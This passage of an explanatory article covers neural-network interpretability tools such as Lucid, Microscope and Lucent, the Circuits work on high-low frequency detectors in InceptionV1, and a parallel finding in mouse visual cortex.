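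Microscope's images all came from Lucid, so anyone could in principle have made them, but generating them for whole networks can take hundreds of hours on graphics processors. Even a single neuron takes some effort. OpenAI estimated that Microscope cut the time to explore neurons from minutes to seconds. No published measurement supports this estimate, but it is plausible because loading a stored image is much quicker than optimizing a new one. The team credited this speed with helping them discover unexpected features, including the high-low frequency detectors that Schubert later studied.

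Every neuron also had its own web address. The announcement gives the example of a researcher who suspects that unit 447 of layer 4c detects cars and gets its input from a wheel detector and a window detector in layer 4b. Links to all three let a sceptical colleague look at them straight away. The links also prevented confusion about which network someone meant, which was a problem because five versions of InceptionV1 were in circulation. Such links were useful to the Circuits project, which depended on people in different places checking claims about individual neurons.

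### Are the tools still usable?

Lucid is now hard to run because it needs version 1 of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning framework, and does not support version 2, according to the *Lucid* README. Google's online notebook service, Colab, switched to version 2 by default in 2020. Users could switch back with one line of code until Colab dropped that option, which broke the notebooks that had made Lucid easy to try. A volunteer proposed an upgrade to TensorFlow 2 in January 2023, but the proposal was still open when the project's owner archived the repository on April 10, 2024, according to GitHub. People can still read and copy the code, and download the package from PyPI's *lucid 0.3.10*.

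The practical replacement is Lucent, an independent adaptation of Lucid for the rival framework PyTorch. A basic run looks almost the same as in Lucid and even uses the same example, channel 476 in mixed4a. The project's description, *torch lucent*, still calls it "pre-alpha", but Ecosyste.ms dates its latest change to March 2025, more recent than Lucid's.

Activation Atlas is a method, so people can apply it with any library that does feature visualization. The original notebooks have the same TensorFlow problem as the rest of Lucid. Ars Electronica, an Austrian media-art institution, has an exhibit based on the Activation Atlas article.

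OpenAI still hosts the announcement of Microscope, but the site itself may no longer work. If it is gone, researchers could recreate the images with Lucent, though this would take a lot of computing time.

Newer tools apply some of the same ideas to models that generate images. In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire released Paint With Ember, whose first-listed author is Schubert's former colleague Nick Cammarata. Users paint a concept such as a boat onto a canvas, and the tool changes the image generator's activations in that area. Six years earlier, "Activation Atlas" had described a similar hypothetical tool, a brush that users could dip into a "tree" activation.

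Goodfire's *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* explains how the tool works. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents activations using a few features from a large collection, finds 10,240 features in one layer of the generator. Hundreds of them can be active in a single image, so the tool uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to combine them into larger concepts, usually three to eight per image. The team credits *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* for this step. They found that the combinations can capture what no single feature does. For example, one mixture of features produced a recognizable cat's head, while the strongest feature in it produced a strange creature. Some features only encode a position, such as the corners of the image, and the pictures for these were often misleading, which is a familiar limit of feature visualization.

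## High-low frequency detectors and the Circuits articles at OpenAI

Lucid and Microscope can show what a neuron responds to, but not how the network computes that response. The Circuits project, which the Clarity team began publishing in March 2020, tried to work this out from the weights. In *Zoom In*, its opening article, Olah and colleagues made three claims:

- Features are the basic unit of neural networks. A feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of neurons in one layer, and is often just a single neuron.
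- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks. The team called this universality.

They described the claims as speculative and compared them to three claims that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the third of which was badly wrong. Universality had the weakest support. The team had seen a couple of simple features in several networks and called this evidence anecdotal. Polysemantic neurons were a problem for the other two claims. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in mixed4c, for example, but the next layer spreads the car signal over neurons that mostly detect dogs. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, a researcher has to consider 25 possible connections.

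Another worry was that the approach might work only for features people already expect, such as curves. The team's main counterexample was high-low frequency detectors, the subject of the only article with Schubert as first author.

His credits elsewhere in the series are more modest. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) credits him with the distributed infrastructure behind many of its experiments. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), a separate article about the image model CLIP, says only that he helped with "general infrastructure." Three other articles in the series credit him with research on high-low frequency detectors. The contribution statement in *Zoom In* mentions his detailed analysis of them, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) mentions a fairly in-depth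 investigation by him and Chelsea Voss, and *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) uses the results of his experiments as an example.

### What the neurons respond to

Spatial frequency measures how quickly an image changes from place to place. Fur and printed text have a high spatial frequency, while a clear sky or an out-of-focus background has a low one. In *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, Schubert, Voss and colleagues (2021) describe 15 neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3a layer that respond to a high frequency on one side and a low frequency on the other. The team found them while going through the model's early layers, which Microscope had made faster. They checked this description in three ways before looking at the weights.

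The team started with feature visualization. The optimized images all show a fine pattern next to a smooth one. This contrast remained when they used the diversity term on one of the neurons, mixed3a 136, which made them fairly confident that the neuron doesn't also respond to something else. The fine side of the images is always green and magenta, which could easily mislead someone who saw only the images. The team suspects the colours are a side effect, because some of the inputs that detect fine texture also respond slightly to them.

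Next, they looked at the photographs that activate mixed3a 136 most. Many show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the mesh of a microphone or the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head. Others show the brushed metal of an MP3 player beside its shiny screen, or the text of a watermark. Frequency can also change where no object ends, as with the watermark, so they distinguish these neurons from boundary detectors.

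The third check used tuning curves, which plot a neuron's response as one property of the input varies. Schubert wrote code that drew a high-frequency pattern beside a low-frequency one, then varied the orientation of the image and the ratio between the two frequencies. Varying the ratio tested whether the orientation results held for more than one pair of patterns. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the 15 neurons covered the full circle. These images also show where a neuron stops responding, which the photographs could not because they were all chosen for high activations. However, the images are artificial patterns that were not in the network's training data.

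In 2019, Brian Wandell pressed the group about not using tuning curves, a standard method in neuroscience. *Zoom In* thanks him for making the work stronger.

The 15 neurons are roughly rotated copies of one detector, a property called equivariance. If x is an image, f(x) is the list of the neurons' activations, and g is a rotation, then:

f(g · x) = g · f(x)

On the right-hand side, g reorders the list. Rotating the picture therefore has the same effect as switching which neuron gives which response. In a trained network this holds only approximately, because one copy may have slightly different weights or be missing.

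### How the network builds them

A network could make such a detector in at least two ways. It could combine earlier neurons that already have an orientation, or it could arrange neurons with no particular orientation so that the arrangement creates one. The weights from conv2d2, the preceding layer, support the second explanation.

Most of the strong inputs to mixed3a 110 fall into two groups. One group activates the neuron from the left and inhibits it from the right, and the other does the reverse. All the detectors have the same two groups of inputs, in different spatial arrangements. One group responds to fine textures in general, and the other to smooth ones.

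Schubert used NMF to test whether the groups were real. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* had applied NMF to activations, with no negative numbers allowed anywhere. For weights this would be a bad restriction, because inhibition is half of the mechanism. He therefore used a one-sided version. If W is the weight from input channel i at relative position (x, y) to detector d, the approximation amounts to:

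W[x, y, i, d] ≈ S₁[x, y, d] × C₁[i] + S₂[x, y, d] × C₂[i]

The lists C₁ and C₂ show how much each input channel belongs to each group, and they can't contain negative numbers. The maps S₁ and S₂ show where each group activates or inhibits a given detector, so their values can be positive or negative. All the detectors share the same two lists and differ only in their maps.

"High-Low Frequency Detectors" calls the two groups the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. The five largest entries listed for the HF-factor in conv2d2 range from 0.93 to 0.55, so no single neuron carries the high-frequency signal. This illustrates the claim that a feature can be a direction instead of a neuron.

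Optimized images showed a generic fine pattern for the HF-factor and a generic smooth one for the LF-factor. But an image can show only particular patterns, so Voss also tested the factors on synthetic images with a single frequency, at wavelengths from the full width of the image down to a tenth of it. As expected, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation.

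The maps are close to mirror images of each other: wherever one factor activates a detector, the other inhibits it. With H and L for the strength of the two factors on each side, a much simplified detector for "fine on the left, smooth on the right" is:

activation = max(0, H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left)

If both sides have the same fine texture, the H terms cancel and the neuron does not activate. If only the left side has fine texture, both differences are positive. Swapping the sides makes the total negative, so the output is zero.

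The network seems to use conv2d2 181 as one more detector of fine texture, although this input looked like an exception because it already responds to a contrast between textures. If it were passing on an orientation of its own, its weights to the detector mixed3a 70 should form a positive stripe down the middle, but they don't.

### What the next layer does with them

To see what the detectors are used for, the team ranked the neurons in the next layer, mixed3b, by the size of their weights from all the high-low frequency detectors (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Eight of the top 20 help detect boundaries. The team called this "by far the primary" use, which seems a little strong when the other 12 do something else. Other neurons that use the detectors respond to bumps, lines, curves or textures.

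Mixed3b 345, for example, detects vertical boundaries between objects. It has strong positive weights from detectors of a frequency change across a vertical line, whichever side has the higher frequency. It also uses edges, colour contrasts and the ends of lines, which makes sense because a blurred background is only one sign that an object has ended. In mixed3b 314, which detects double boundaries, negative weights mark places where a surface should continue without a break.

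All this evidence about how the network uses the detectors comes from reading weights. Schubert's article reports no experiment that switched off the 15 neurons and measured the effect on the boundary detectors or the network's accuracy. This is a gap, since *Zoom In* had argued that circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands one should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. Cammarata and colleagues went further in their work on curves, setting the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand and finding that these responded much like the originals across a range of curvatures and orientations. *Zoom In* had suggested that the same test would work for high-low frequency detectors, with some tweaking, but Schubert's article doesn't include it.

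### How far to trust the weights

The layers conv2d2 and mixed3a are not directly connected. Between them is a bottleneck, a step that squeezes the channels into a much smaller number. If a is the list of activations in conv2d2, B the weights into the bottleneck and K the weights out of it, the network computes:

max(0, K · max(0, B · a))

The team left out the inner max and worked with the product K · B, which they call expanded weights. They traced the factors back another layer, to conv2d1, in a similar way. Schubert and colleagues admit in a footnote that removing these non-linear steps is "not a great approximation" of what the network does, but they defend the approach as a reasonable guide to how an earlier neuron would affect a later one if the neurons in between were active.

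High-low frequency detectors also provide the clearest example of this method failing. Let d be the amount of fine detail on the left minus the amount on the right. One detector outputs roughly max(0, d), and its mirror image outputs max(0, −d). A boundary detector that adds the two gets |d|, which is large whenever the sides differ. The method leaves out the max steps, so the sum becomes d + (−d), or zero. Voss and colleagues show this with mixed3b 345. Its expanded weights from conv2d2 89, two layers back, are almost zero, even though conv2d2 89 influences it strongly in both directions. Schubert's article traces the circuit from conv2d2 to mixed3a and then separately from mixed3a to mixed3b, which avoids this mistake.

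The two factors may also look so clean partly because of how Google's engineers designed InceptionV1. Its bottleneck means that a product such as K · B already describes many connections through a small number of channels, which is very similar to what NMF does. "High-Low Frequency Detectors" raises this point and reports similar factors in other networks that don't have this bottleneck. This is convincing evidence that the factors aren't a quirk of one design. But the article doesn't report how much of the weights the two factors account for, so it doesn't show how complete the explanation is.

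### Other networks

The team found individual neurons that behave like high-low frequency detectors in three other classifiers, at similar depths, where depth is the layer's number divided by the total number of layers.

| Network | Layer | Approximate depth |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV1 | mixed3a | 33% |
| InceptionV4 | Mixed_5a | 33% |
| AlexNet | Conv2D_2 | 29% |
| ResNetV2-50 | B2_U1_conv2 | 29% |

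Schubert also ran NMF on the weights in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and InceptionV3. In each network, he found one high-frequency factor and one low-frequency factor in nearly symmetric arrangements. This is better evidence for universality than *Zoom In* had offered a year earlier. *Zoom In* had argued that researchers should not only find similar-looking neurons in several networks but also show that the same weight structure forms between them. Schubert's results show this for a single step of one circuit.

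The networks are still similar, since all are convolutional networks trained on photographs, mostly from ImageNet. The team also found candidate detectors in a version of AlexNet trained on Places, but that dataset consists of photographs of scenes. Cameras blur whatever is out of focus, so the detectors may reflect a property of photographs as much as a general principle of vision. The team expects most practical datasets to produce them but accepts that an artificial one might not.

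### Who did what

Olah first noted high-low frequency detectors as a research direction. Schubert wrote the code for the detectors' tuning curves and for NMF in InceptionV1 and the other networks, and designed the figures for these results. With Olah's help, Voss wrote the code that tested the two factors on single frequencies. Voss also designed the figures for that test and for the use of the detectors in later layers. Voss and Schubert wrote the text, with feedback from Olah. According to the contribution statement, the work is hard to divide and drew on circuits research by all five authors.

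### A parallel in the mouse brain

*Zoom In* had raised the possibility that artificial networks could predict features that biologists would later find in brains. Some neuroscientists had told the team that high-low frequency detectors might be a candidate. Schubert and colleagues ended their article by suggesting that frequency detection might be common in natural vision.

In February 2026, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported something similar in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*. They showed 5,100 photographs to awake mice while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what the eyes see. Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response to any image. For each neuron, they used these models to create one image that should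 excite it most and 20 others that differed from each other as much as possible while producing at least 85% of the maximum predicted response. This is close to feature visualization with a diversity term. The next day, they showed the synthetic images to the same mice.

Many neurons had a receptive field (the part of the scene they respond to) that divided in two. The neuron required a fixed pattern in one part and responded to almost any piece of a particular texture in the other. Some of the results come from recordings in mice, and others only from the models.

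| Result | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The 20 varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the best image | Mice |
| Images built from a fixed part and a texture part produced 86% of the response to the varied images, compared with 31% for images built from texture alone | Mice |
| Blanking the texture part of the best image cut the response to 33%, and blanking the fixed part cut it to 74% | Mice |
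| The texture part had the higher typical frequency in 77% of neurons, and the lower one in 5% | Images made with the models |
| When objects and backgrounds were replaced with striped patterns, 99% of neurons responded most to an image containing a boundary | Models |

The recordings are strong evidence for the two-part structure. The researchers mostly tested neurons for which the models predicted a lot of variety, but a random selection gave similar results. The evidence on frequency is less direct. The 77% figure describes images the researchers synthesized for 1,200 neurons, and they did not vary the frequency in each part separately in live mice. When they did so in the models, using natural textures, the effect was weak, with a typical correlation between frequency and predicted response of −0.14 for the fixed part and 0.09 for the texture part.

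Ding and colleagues write that the two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors in artificial networks, citing Schubert's article (reference 48). They also cite *Feature Visualization* for artificial neurons that respond to textures.

The mouse neurons differ from the artificial detectors in several ways, though. They need a specific pattern in one part of the receptive field, whereas the artificial detectors combine two general texture signals, neither of which depends much on orientation. The frequency difference defines the 15 neurons in InceptionV1 but is only a tendency in mice. In the models, 22% of the mouse neurons responded most to boundaries where only the orientation of the stripes changed, compared with 39% for boundaries where only the frequency changed and 38% for those where both did.

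The two studies also aren't fully independent. Ding and colleagues modelled the mouse neurons with convolutional networks and ImageNet photographs, so some of the similarity could come from the method. They reduced this risk by trying different model designs and by testing the images in mice, but those tests support the two-part structure more directly than the preference for frequency boundaries. And their study was an open-ended search for whatever a neuron tolerates, not a planned test of the earlier suggestion. (Sophia Sanborn, one of the co-authors, is probably the person of that name whom *Zoom In* thanks for discussing its connections to neuroscience.)

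The biggest difference is how much researchers know about the wiring. In InceptionV1, they can see from the weights that fine-texture signals arrive from one side and smooth-texture signals from the other. Ding and colleagues examined connections between mouse neurons using a separate dataset that combines recordings with electron microscopy. They found that neurons tend to tolerate more variation than the neurons that feed into them. But they followed the outputs of only 19 neurons and did not test whether a two-part neuron gets its high- and low-frequency signals from separate groups of inputs.
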